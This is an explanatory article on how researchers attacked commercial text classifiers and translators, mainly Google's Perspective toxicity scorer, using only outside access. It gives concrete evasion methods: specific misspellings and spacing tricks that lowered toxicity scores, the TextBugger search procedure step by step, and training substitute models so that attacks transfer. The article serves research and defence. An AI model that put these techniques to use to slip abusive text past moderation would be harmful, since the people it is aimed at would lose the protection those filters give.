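# Attacks on commercial text services: toxicity scoring, translation APIs and what they predicted about closed language models

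## What are these text services, and what can an outsider see of them?

A commercial text service is a program that a company runs on its own servers and lets others use through an API (application programming interface). Customers send text and get a result back, but they can't inspect the program itself. Two common kinds are machine translators and toxicity scorers. A toxicity scorer rates how offensive a comment is likely to seem to readers, and websites use it to moderate their comment sections. From 2017 on, researchers with only an ordinary customer's access made both kinds fail badly by sending text, reading the reply and trying again. Companies offer many of the language models behind today's chatbots through the same kind of access, so these attacks were an early test of how closed models would fare.

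### Perspective

The main toxicity scorer in this history is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Fortune (2017) reported its launch on 23 February 2017 and its makers' hope that it would rescue comment sections from trolls. A publisher sends in a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which Perspective's demonstration website showed as a percentage.

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion." To train a program to recognise such comments, Google and Jigsaw collected examples from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate each one. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, say the companies collected millions of comments, while Google's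 launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, mentions only hundreds of thousands with human labels. According to Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, paid online workers read each comment without the conversation around it and rated it on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, whereas the workers' instructions required only one of them.

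The score estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic, not how severe the comment is, so a routine insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. A score of 0.9 also does not mean that nine in ten readers would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, as Hartmann and colleagues note, and no real comment section has that balance.

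Publishers and platforms decided for themselves how to use the score. When Perspective launched, the New York Times was reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day by hand and allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles. It used Perspective to sort the queue and, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, was able to triple the number of articles open to comment. Coral, a commenting platform, gave commenters a chance to reword before posting. FACEIT, a gaming platform, issued warnings and bans based on the score, which users could appeal to a human moderator. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, had advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

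Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, and the company later reported almost two billion. The service ends on 31 December 2026 because, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has moved on and fewer customers want a separate tool for toxicity scoring. Its errors have affected much more than comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training text for language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate such models, mostly by scoring their output.

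### From a comment to a score

In February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues recorded a score of 89% for "It's stupid and wrong", one of the sample sentences on the demonstration website.

A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as toxic and not toxic) first cuts the text into tokens, the units it treats as single items. If the tokens are words, the example sentence has four. The program looks up each token in its vocabulary, a list fixed before training, and replaces it with a row of numbers called an embedding. The version of Perspective that Rieder and Skop studied used a public method called GloVe, which derives the numbers from which words appear near each other in very large bodies of text. Words that appear near similar words get similar rows, so the row for "stupid" resembles the row for "dumb".

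A neural network then works on the rows. Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Distillation*, describe a toxicity network built at Jigsaw that has 300 pattern detectors for each length of token sequence from two to six. Every detector slides along the comment, and the network keeps only its strongest response, wherever in the comment that occurred. This leaves 1,500 numbers. A typical classifier combines such numbers into a weighted sum, z, and converts the sum into a score:

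score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2.09 gives 0.89. In a sentence this short, nearly all the push towards "toxic" comes from a single word, and the rest expresses ordinary disagreement.

Now swap two letters, so that the insult becomes "stuipd". The effect depends on what the model uses as its tokens.

| Tokens | "stupid" | "stuipd" |
|---|---|---|
| Words | stupid | the unknown token |
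| Word pieces | stupid | stu + ip + d |
| Characters | s, t, u, p, i, d | s, t, u, i, p, d |

If a misspelling is missing from a model's word vocabulary, the model replaces it with the unknown token, a single placeholder for all missing words. The network then receives the same row of numbers for "stuipd" as for a rare surname or a string of random letters, so the insult is lost before scoring. Some typos may avoid this, since a vocabulary gathered from the web can include common misspellings with rows of their own. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that Perspective gave the same 34% score to most random and misspelled words. They did not look into the cause, but a shared placeholder would produce that pattern.

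Word-piece vocabularies contain common words whole, plus fragments from which the program can assemble almost anything else. The split in the table is an illustration, since each vocabulary divides words differently. The misspelling is no longer an unknown word, but its fragments also occur in many harmless words, and the network has to have learned that this particular sequence stands for "stupid". Even a large vocabulary does not solve this problem. One of the models that Chvasta and colleagues trained had 200,000 pieces, and there are far more ways than that to misspell English.

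For a character model the change is small, because the six letters are the same and only two have swapped places. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, blame rigid vocabularies for the weakness to misspellings, emoji and disguised spellings, and their newer Perspective model takes in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Such a model still has to learn from examples which garbled spellings go with which words. It also has more to process, since "It's stupid and wrong" is four words but 21 characters, and this matters for a service that has to answer almost instantly.

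### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a human reads it as before. The change is called the perturbation. Misspelling a word to lower a text's score creates an adversarial example, whereas an accidental typo is just noise. For toxicity, Hosseini and colleagues require that the altered text keep its abusive language and still receive a significantly lower score. They had examples the day after Perspective's launch, made with misspelled and broken-up insults.

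The part of the definition about human readers is easy to neglect. Replacing "stupid" with "mistaken" will probably lower the score, but it also removes the insult, so the scorer has made no error. Hosseini and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and an earlier method for rewriting social media posts so that a program would misjudge the author's gender. A human reader of the rewritten post might misjudge it too, so the mistake does not distinguish the program from a person.

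The condition is fairly easy to meet with images, because a tiny change to every pixel can be invisible. Text offers fewer such changes. Readers can usually see that a letter is missing or doubled, so the attacker relies on their ability to understand the text anyway. Studies should test how much damage readers will tolerate, because falling scores cover only half of the definition.

For a translation system, the corresponding failure is a wrong translation of a sentence whose meaning is plain to a human. Researchers also use the term "adversarial example" more loosely. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) includes some nonsense strings that the system translates into vulgar or threatening sentences. These strings never had a meaning for a human to recognize, but the output is still a problem for a company with its name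 on it.

### The translators

Wallace and colleagues studied three commercial translators: Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing translator and Systran. Google Translate began in 2006 with statistics on how often words and short phrases occur, switched to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Google's Gemini models. Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, reports more than a billion users a month, around a trillion words and almost 250 languages. Systran is older and more specialised. It began in 1960s California, covers 55 languages and sells to governments and companies. Slator's *ChapsVision Acquires Systran* (2024) reported that a French data-processing firm had bought it.

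Mistakes by these services can do harm even without an attacker. Wallace and colleagues describe the arrest of a person whose Arabic Facebook post saying "good morning" was translated as "attack them".

A neural translator starts much as a classifier does, with tokens and embeddings, but it outputs a new sentence one token at a time instead of a single number.

### What comes back

Someone who has the model has white-box access. They can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the input would shift the output, and use it to find the word in a sentence where a change would affect the output most. Someone with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its design or its training data. Everyone who attacked Perspective or the translators from outside had black-box access.

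An outsider with only black-box access to a service may still know something about how it was built. Jigsaw published a good deal about Perspective, including 100,000 Wikipedia comments with ten human judgements each, listed in Jigsaw's *Research*. Conversation AI kept other training comments private at the request of the people who had contributed them. An outsider could therefore train a rough stand-in for Perspective on similar data, but not an exact replica. The translation companies disclosed less, and Wallace and colleagues did not know the three systems' design or training data.

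The form of the reply matters as much. Suppose a website hides every comment that scores above 0.8, and an attacker's comment scores 0.89. One alteration brings it down to 0.88 and another to 0.83. An attacker who can see these scores keeps the second alteration and adds further changes to lower the score. If the site returns only a label, "hidden" or "published", the attacker can't tell that either alteration helped. The attacker learns something only when a change happens to bring the score down to 0.8 or below, and will usually need many more attempts.

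Many of the people whose comments Perspective judged were in the label-only position. A FACEIT player, for example, saw a warning or a ban but not the score behind it. Hiding the score gave a site limited protection, because Perspective's demonstration website showed the score for any phrase a visitor typed in. An attacker could test and revise a comment there, then post it on a site that used the same model.

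The translation services that Wallace and colleagues queried returned text without probabilities. This hinders attacks that work by gradually lowering a score, because when an altered sentence gets the same translation as the original, the attacker cannot tell how close the change came to causing an error. But translations are useful for copying a model, since a rival can use each one as a training example. A twenty-word translation also conveys much more information than a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit.

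An outsider cannot be sure that a service is running the same model from one month to the next. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of changes, according to Hartmann and colleagues. When an old attack stops working, the company may have fixed the flaw, or a routine update may have happened to shift it to other inputs.

### Measuring a translation

Since translators give no score, researchers need some other way to say how good a translation is. The usual one is BLEU, a measure from 2002 that runs from 0 to 100 and records how far a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation, normally a human one. Let p₁ be the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. A repeated sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it. Then

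BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for leaving things out. It equals 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the translation.

BLEU can score a translation that gets a fact wrong almost twice as high as one that gets it right. If the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and a translator produces "the committee will meet again on Tuesday morning", seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven two-word sequences, four of the six three-word sequences and three of the five four-word sequences. These four shares multiply to 0.25, the fourth root of 0.25 is 0.71, and the lengths are equal, so BLEU is 71. A second translator keeps the correct day and the meaning with "the panel will gather again on Monday morning",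 but the shares are 6/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5, so BLEU is only 38.

Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of this, and they compare systems only on the same test. On a standard set of English news sentences for translation into German, Wallace and colleagues measured 32.9 for Bing, 32.0 for Google and 27.8 for Systran. On TED talks the three were closer, at 32.7, 32.0 and 32.0. A good translation can differ from the reference in most of its phrasing, so a score in the low thirties does not mean that two sentences in three are wrong. Researchers can also use one system's output as the reference for another's. The score then measures how similar the two systems' translations are, which is what someone copying a translator wants to know.

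## How did misspellings defeat Google's toxicity scorer?

Hosseini and colleagues ran their attack through Perspective's demonstration website on 24 February 2017, and a University of Washington press release says they posted their paper three days later.

### Nine phrases

The website offered sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election. Hosseini and colleagues took nine that scored 79% or more and altered the insulting words by hand. They put a dot between two letters, doubled a letter, swapped two letters or put spaces between all the letters of a word. They also made a second version of each comment that kept the original spelling but negated the insult, usually with "not".

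| Altered phrase | Original score | Altered | Negated instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| … If you think differently you're an idiiot | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| They're st.upid, it's getting warmer … | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| They are liberal i.diots who are un.educated | 90% | 15% | 83% |
| idiiots. backward thinking people. nationaalists … l.ies | 80% | 17% | 74% |
| They are st.upid and ig.norant with no class | 91% | 11% | 84% |
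| It's stuipd and wrong | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| If they voted for Hilary they are id.iots | 90% | 12% | 81% |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a mo.ron | 80% | 13% | 65% |
| S c r e w you trump supporters | 79% | 17% | 68% |

Doubling one letter in "idiot" lowered a comment's toxicity score from 84% to 20%, and adding a dot to "stupid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. The average score fell from 85% to 14%. Lower scores were probably possible, because the researchers wanted to show a variety of errors and did not search for the misspelling that lowered each score most.

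The nine results show that the attack could work, but not how often. Hosseini and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps trying changes until the score drops, but they don't report how many changes they tried or how many failed. Some must have failed, because they also call Perspective "somewhat robust" to phrases whose toxic words they had modified at random. The phrases were also easy targets, because they are short and nearly all their toxicity comes from one to three plain insults. Nobody asked readers whether the altered versions were still offensive, although "idiiot" almost certainly is.

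Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tried the idea on a larger scale. They took 24 comments from the same website, including all nine in the table, and had a program produce 1,000 distorted versions of each. The program altered the toxic words by replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, inserting punctuation or spaces, and repeating letters. The average score fell below 50% for 18 of the 24 comments when the program altered about half of the letters, and for 22 when it altered nearly all of them.

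The heavier distortion is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may not be able to read the distorted words. The lighter setting turned "idiots" into "!d10ts", which most people can read, but the heavier one turned "stupid" into "s7uuupi-d,". Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano concede that the attack fails once people can't read the insult.

### A dictionary of misspellings

Hosseini and colleagues noticed that a misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others. For example, two of their nine phrases contain "st.upid", and both scores fell sharply. An attacker could therefore build a dictionary of one or more working misspellings for each insult and reuse it without further testing.

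One would expect this if Perspective looked up words one at a time. If a misspelling weren't in its vocabulary, Perspective would miss the insult in every sentence that used that spelling. The score would then depend on the remaining words, which in the phrase that fell to 2% are about enjoying warm weather.

The 34% score for nonsense words had suggested a shared placeholder, and a dispute over names added some evidence for it. ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a blog post about bias in Perspective, reports a score of 4% for "Hello, my name is Emily" and 21% for the same sentence with "Shaniqua". According to an April 2018 update to the post, the Perspective team denied any bias against the names and attributed the higher scores to how the system handled words outside its vocabulary. If so, the same design choice made a friendly greeting look more toxic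 and an insult look much less toxic when they contained an unknown word.

Common typos are less useful to an attacker because a model's vocabulary may include them. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that artificial misspellings generally harmed question-answering models more than natural ones did.

### Insults with "not" in front

Negating the insults lowered the scores by only 6 to 15 points. "Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron" still scored 65%.

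*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) describes Perspective's toxicity classifier as a convolutional neural network, which slides pattern detectors across the text. A detector that responds to "moron" will respond even when "not a" comes before it. The network can learn that "not a moron" is harmless, but only if its training comments contain enough examples, and people rarely write that phrase.

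Some of the negated phrases are poor tests. "It's not stupid and wrong", for example, is awkward English and could mean that something is wrong but not stupid. The general finding has held up in other tests. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano negated all 24 of their comments and still got high scores, although the scores had drifted down between February and September 2017. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) found that Perspective correctly classified only 3.8% of negated hateful statements as non-hateful.

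The misspellings caused missed detections and the negations caused false alarms. A website can normally trade one kind of error for the other by moving its threshold, the score above which it hides a comment, but that would not have helped with these phrases. The highest-scoring disguised insult got 20% and the lowest-scoring negated insult got 65%, so any threshold low enough to catch even one disguised insult would also have hidden all nine negated ones.

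### Feedback and possible defences

The demonstration website also let visitors say whether they agreed with a score. Hosseini and colleagues took this as a sign that Perspective learned from the answers and warned of a poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. A group of users could keep reporting an abusive phrase as harmless until a retrained model gave it a low score. The worry was reasonable, but the researchers did not test the attack, and they did not know whether or how Jigsaw used the feedback.

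The researchers suggested three defences and saw problems with the first two. Jigsaw could add misspelled insults to the training data (adversarial training), but it could not cover every variant of every word. It could run a spell checker before scoring, but this might cause more false alarms, for instance by turning an unusual surname into an insult. Or a website could temporarily block users whose comments repeatedly failed the toxicity check. Blocking is less effective because an attacker can do all the testing on the demonstration website.

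Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built a filter more specialised than a spell checker. It searches each comment for disguised versions of the toxic terms on its list and restores the plain spelling before Perspective scores the text. When the distortion was light, the filter brought the average score back to within 3 points of the original for 21 of the 24 comments. Processing took about twice as long. The test favoured the filter, however, because its list came from the same 24 comments.

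Jigsaw welcomed the criticism. The BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos* quotes Jigsaw product manager CJ Adams as saying "It's great to see research like this", and reports that Jigsaw said the tool was still in development. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, told the BBC that Jigsaw would probably start adding adversarial examples to its training set.

### Word models and character models

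Hosseini and colleagues could only guess at what happened inside Perspective. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research, so they knew how each one processed text. Five split text into words. The other two used character n-grams, meaning every sequence of one to five characters in the text.

The researchers wrote six automatic attacks and ran each on all seven classifiers. Two altered words, one by swapping letters and the other by replacing letters with similar-looking digits (leetspeak). The letter-swapping attack kept each word's first and last letters in place because psychologists had found that changes in the middle interfere less with reading. Two more attacks changed word boundaries by adding or removing spaces. The last two appended 10 to 50 harmless words to the unchanged hateful text.

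They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that really are hateful) and recall R (the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that catches no hateful text scores 0.

| Attack | Two character models | Five word models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43 to 0.76 |
| Swapped letters | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
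| Leetspeak | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Common English words added | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Words typical of harmless training text added | 0.47 to 0.48 | 0.01 to 0.50 |

The word "stupid" contains 20 sequences of one to five characters. Swapping the "p" and "i" to produce "stuipd" leaves nine of them intact: the six single letters, "st", "tu" and "stu". That gives a character model enough evidence to flag the word as possibly toxic, while a word model that doesn't have "stuipd" in its vocabulary gets no evidence from it.

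How a word model treats an unknown token depends on what it learned about that token in training, which can be an accident of the data. One classifier correctly recognised 89% of tweets that were offensive but not hateful, an unusually high share, because it didn't know many of their words. Gröndahl and colleagues found that more than 40% of the words in an average tweet from this set were missing from its vocabulary, and that the model had learned to associate the unknown token with harmless text.

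Adversarial training helped against most of the attacks. It worked especially well against leetspeak, because the program always makes the same replacements and the model can learn the new spellings. One word model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.09 under the leetspeak attack and returned to 0.77 after retraining. Retraining did almost nothing to help the word models against removed spaces, and their scores stayed at 0.02 or below. They treat a comment without spaces as one long word, which they can only learn by seeing that exact comment in training. The character models could be protected by deleting all spaces in both training and use, which lowered their scores by at most 0.03.

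Some of the difference between the character and word models may come from their data, because both character models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all five word models on tweets. The Wikipedia comments were also longer, with a median of 42 words against about 20 for the tweets, so adding 10 to 50 words diluted them less. The word models' collapse when spaces were removed is more convincing, because it follows directly from how they divide text.

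In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison with newer technology. They trained 14 language models that differed only in how they split text into tokens, then tested them on simple factual questions with errors added. With spelling and grammar errors in English, the model that reads bytes lost 4% of its accuracy, against an average of 11% for all 14. With noisier English text, including typos and lookalike characters, it lost 14%, against an average of 15%. Small units still seem to help, but the advantage is much smaller than in 2018. The competing models now mostly use word pieces, so they no longer discard unfamiliar spellings.

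### Removing the spaces and adding "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues then combined two of their attacks by removing every space from a hateful text and adding the word "love" at the end. "It's stupid and wrong" becomes "It'sstupidandwrong love", which a person can still read with a little effort.

A word model splits the altered comment at its one remaining space and gets two items. The first, the insult with its spaces removed, isn't in the model's vocabulary, so the model replaces all of it with the unknown token. With that token alone, the result would depend on whether the model happened to associate unknown words with hateful or harmless text. But the second item, "love", is the only word the model recognises, and it occurs mainly in harmless text, so the model classifies the comment as harmless.

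All five word models fell to an F1 score of 0.01 or less. The two character models fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, because the letters of a word like "stupid" are still next to each other in the joined-up text.

Character models remain vulnerable to added words because a typical classifier adds up evidence from the whole text. Each friendly word shifts the total towards "harmless", and enough of them can get a hateful comment classified as harmless. Spammers had used the same trick against email filters years earlier. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that ordinary classification is a poor fit for the task, because a comment containing a hateful sentence is hateful however much friendly text surrounds it. They recommend methods, including old-fashioned keyword lists, that look for abuse and ignore the rest of the text.

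They acknowledge that removing spaces makes text noticeably harder to read, but they assume an abuser would accept this as long as the target could work out the message. They did not test this on readers.

### The nine phrases in 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues also gave Perspective the nine phrases from 2017, first with the original alterations and then with their own attack.

| Altered words | Altered, 2017 | Altered, 2018 | Unaltered, 2018 | No spaces, plus "love", 2018 |
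|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 20% | 94% | 95% | 35% |
| st.upid | 2% | 38% | 92% | 37% |
| i.diots, un.educated | 15% | 79% | 98% | 37% |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 17% | 90% | 95% | 37% |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 11% | 53% | 97% | 37% |
| stuipd | 17% | 82% | 88% | 35% |
| id.iots | 12% | 70% | 99% | 15% |
| mo.ron | 13% | 64% | 96% | 35% |
| S c r e w | 17% | 78% | 90% | 35% |

Perspective had become much harder to fool with the old alterations, and the altered phrases' average score rose from 14% to 72%. A general rise in scores can explain only a small part of this, since the unaltered phrases went up by 9 points on average. The improvement was uneven. The three phrases with doubled or swapped letters all reached at least 82%, while the five altered only with dots ranged from 38% to 79%.

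The new attack brought all nine phrases below 40%, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of them scored between 35% and 37%, even though the phrases differ in length and in their insults. Perspective probably reduced each one to nearly the same input. These scores are also close to the 34% that it gave nonsense words in 2017, so removing the spaces may explain most of the drop and adding "love" very little. Gröndahl and colleagues did not publish scores for the joined-up phrases without "love", which would have shown how much each change contributed. This part of their study has the same weakness as the original, since it relies on nine phrases from a demonstration website.

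They concluded that Jigsaw had updated Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues found that there was no change log, so nobody outside the company can say which change made the difference. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of the toxicity model for Jigsaw, but it examined bias against comments that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims, not misspellings. Jigsaw may have added misspelled insults to the training data, as Burnap expected, but if it had simply copied in the published examples, "st.upid" should have scored well above 38%. Nobody will be able to run the nine phrases again after the service closes.

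## How can an attack be searched for, or built on another model?

Hosseini and colleagues misspelled the insults in their nine phrases by hand. A program can do the same to thousands of texts, but it needs a way to decide which words to change and how. If a service returns a score, the program can try changes and keep the ones that lower it. It can also work out the changes on a model the attacker owns and send only the finished text to the service.

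### Searching by score

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, describe a search method of the same name that works on any text classifier that returns scores. For a toxic comment, it runs as follows:

1. Send each sentence to the service separately. Discard the sentences that the service labels harmless and put the rest in order, highest score first.
2. Delete each word of the top sentence in turn and record how far the score falls. This fall is the word's weight.
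3. Take the word with the largest weight, try five kinds of change on it, and keep the one that lowers the score most.
4. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise move to the next word, and after that to the next sentence.

The five changes are adding a space inside the word, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking character or a nearby key, and replacing the whole word with one that has a similar embedding. Some are restricted. For example, TextBugger adds spaces only to words of fewer than six letters, because the halves of a longer word could be words. A separate model compares the altered text with the original, and the search stops without a result if their similarity falls to 0.8 or less, where 1 means identical.

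Suppose a service labels comments toxic when they score above 0.5, and it gives 0.93 to "I read your edit. You are a nasty idiot. Please stop." (All scores here are invented.) On their own, the three sentences score 0.04, 0.97 and 0.11, so the program keeps only the middle one. Deleting "idiot" lowers the comment's score to 0.60, a weight of 0.33. Deleting "nasty" lowers it to 0.81, a weight of 0.12, and deleting any of the other three words makes almost no difference. The program starts with "idiot" and then moves to "nasty".

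| Change | "idiot" | Score | "nasty" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a space | idi ot | 0.71 | nas ty | 0.47 |
| Delete a letter | idot | 0.79 | naty | 0.51 |
| Swap two letters | idoit | 0.85 | natsy | 0.46 |
| Replace a letter | idi0t | 0.62 | n@sty | 0.41 |
| Replace the word | moron | 0.92 | mean | 0.57 |

The best change to "idiot" lowers the score to 0.62, which still counts as toxic. With "idi0t" in place, the best change to "nasty" lowers it to 0.41 and the search ends. The search used 19 queries: one for the whole comment, three for the sentences, five for the deletions and ten for the changes. If each of the comment's 11 words could stay the same or change in any of five ways, there would be about 363 million versions to test.

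If the service returned only a label, the program could not rank the words, because the comment stays toxic whichever one it deletes.

Real texts take more queries than the example. In *HateBench* (2025), Shen and colleagues ran several attacks on 120 hateful texts written by language models. TextBugger averaged 194 queries per text on Perspective, and they report that most attacks used more than half of their queries to find the important words. A website that limits how often users can post would probably notice this many queries, but an attacker who queries the API directly avoids that problem.

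TextBugger improved on DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues had published earlier in 2018 in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. DeepWordBug also ranks words by their effect on the score. One of its ranking methods replaces each word with the unknown token. Another measures how much each word changes the score when added to the words before it. DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words with a random letter change and doesn't test alternatives, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

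Gao and colleagues tested it on eight collections of news stories, reviews, emails and other texts. With up to 30 letter changes per text, the best ranking method cut a word model's accuracy by an average of 68%, compared with 7% for misspelling randomly chosen words. For a character model, the figures were 48% and 11%.

Thirty changes is a lot for some of these texts. The news stories averaged 41 words, and each change to the word model's input misspelled a different word, so the attack could misspell nearly three-quarters of a typical story. It is also hard to see why random misspellings did so little damage there, since 30 of them would have hit most of the important words too. The spam result is more convincing, because the emails averaged 190 words and the attack changed only about 16% of those words.

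### Results on commercial services

Li and colleagues ran both methods on ten sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. Nine were online services and the tenth was fastText, a downloadable model from Facebook. The table gives the share of film reviews on which each attack succeeded. DeepWordBug always changed 10% of the words.

| Sentiment classifier | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
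|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| TextProcessing | 57.3% | 97.2% | 8.9% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| TheySay | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| ParallelDots | 79.6% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| Aylien | 63.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% |
| Facebook fastText | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Google Cloud | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Mashape | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% |

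The reviews averaged 216 words, so TextBugger changed about three words per review on Amazon's service and 12 on Microsoft's. In one review, altering "unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak" changed Amazon's rating from 100% negative to 89% positive. On a second set of reviews, which averaged 32 words, TextBugger's success rate ranged from 65.5% to 98.8%.

Toxicity detectors held up better.

| Toxicity detector | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
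|---|---|---|---|
| ParallelDots | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |
| IBM | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| Facebook fastText | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |

The comments came from a public Wikipedia dataset that Jigsaw had released for a competition, and Li and colleagues trained the IBM and fastText detectors on it themselves. Perspective classified 98.7% of the unaltered comments correctly, far more than any other detector, perhaps because Jigsaw had trained it on some of the same material. TextBugger still succeeded against Perspective in 60.1% of cases by changing 5.6% of the words, or about three in an average comment.

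The difference between sentiment and toxicity probably comes from the texts. A film review often mixes praise and criticism, so changing a few words can change how it is classified. Many toxic comments contain several plain insults, and the attack has to disguise enough of them to have the same effect.

### Can people still read the altered texts?

Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to paid online workers and asked for the sentiment or toxicity of each. The workers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They also marked anything that looked wrong, and found only 30% of the errors the attack had added, compared with 38% of those already there.

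This is better evidence than the earlier attacks on Perspective had, but it is weaker for long texts than it looks. A reader can tell that a 200-word review is negative even if three of its words are illegible, whereas in a short insult the altered words may make up the whole text.

Shen and colleagues used a stricter test. Three of them read samples of the texts that had fooled a detector and judged whether each was still as hateful as before and still aimed at the same group. For TextBugger on Perspective, 84.6% of the sampled texts passed. Since the attack had fooled Perspective on 84.9% of the texts it was tried on, about 72% of attempts produced a text that was both undetected and as hateful as the original.

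TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, fooled Perspective on 96.6% of the texts, more than any other attack. But only 73.3% of its sampled results passed the same test, mainly because it had often replaced the name of the group the text targeted. When the researchers barred it from changing those names, its success rate fell to 85.2% and the share that passed rose to 95.4%. Multiplying the two figures gives about 71% for the unrestricted attack and 81% for the restricted one, so the restricted attack was better.

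*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on the same 120 texts and got nearly the same figures. But it found that OpenAI's moderation service, another of the targets, had classed six of the texts as harmless before any attack. On a new random sample, success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on average, and the attacks ranked in almost the same order. With samples this small, differences of a few points between attacks mean little.

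### Attacks that transfer

An attacker who can't see scores, or who would be blocked after a hundred queries, can use another model to search for adversarial text. This works only if the text also fools the service, which researchers call transfer.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported transfer between image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Many of the images they altered to fool one neural network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and networks trained on an entirely separate set of images.

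In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used this observation to attack commercial systems. MetaMind, Amazon and Google all offered to train a classifier automatically on a customer's data and host it. The researchers had each company train one to recognise handwritten digits, then attacked it as outsiders. Although the companies hosted these classifiers, only the researchers relied on them.

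To attack the Amazon and Google classifiers, researchers collected 100 images of digits, had the service label them, and trained a substitute model on the labels. Because they owned the substitute, they could compute its gradient and see which small changes to an image would most affect its output. They made those changes to a copy of every image, had the service label the new images, and retrained the substitute on the larger set. Each round doubled the number of images, so k rounds took 100 × 2^k queries. After three rounds, or 800 queries, they used the substitute to produce adversarial images. Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96% of these and Google's mislabeled 89%. In a similar attack with six rounds, MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84%.

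Papernot and colleagues used only the labels that Amazon's service returned and ignored the probabilities, so hiding the scores would stop TextBugger but not this attack. The substitute model didn't have to be very accurate either. One whose training began with digits drawn on a laptop trackpad recognised only 67% of test images, but 79% of the adversarial images made with it fooled MetaMind's classifier.

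Training the substitute on the service's own answers makes transfer more reliable. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, attackers who train a model on their own data rely partly on luck, but they can improve their chances with more effort if they train it to mimic the target. Wallace and colleagues later used such copies to attack commercial translation services.

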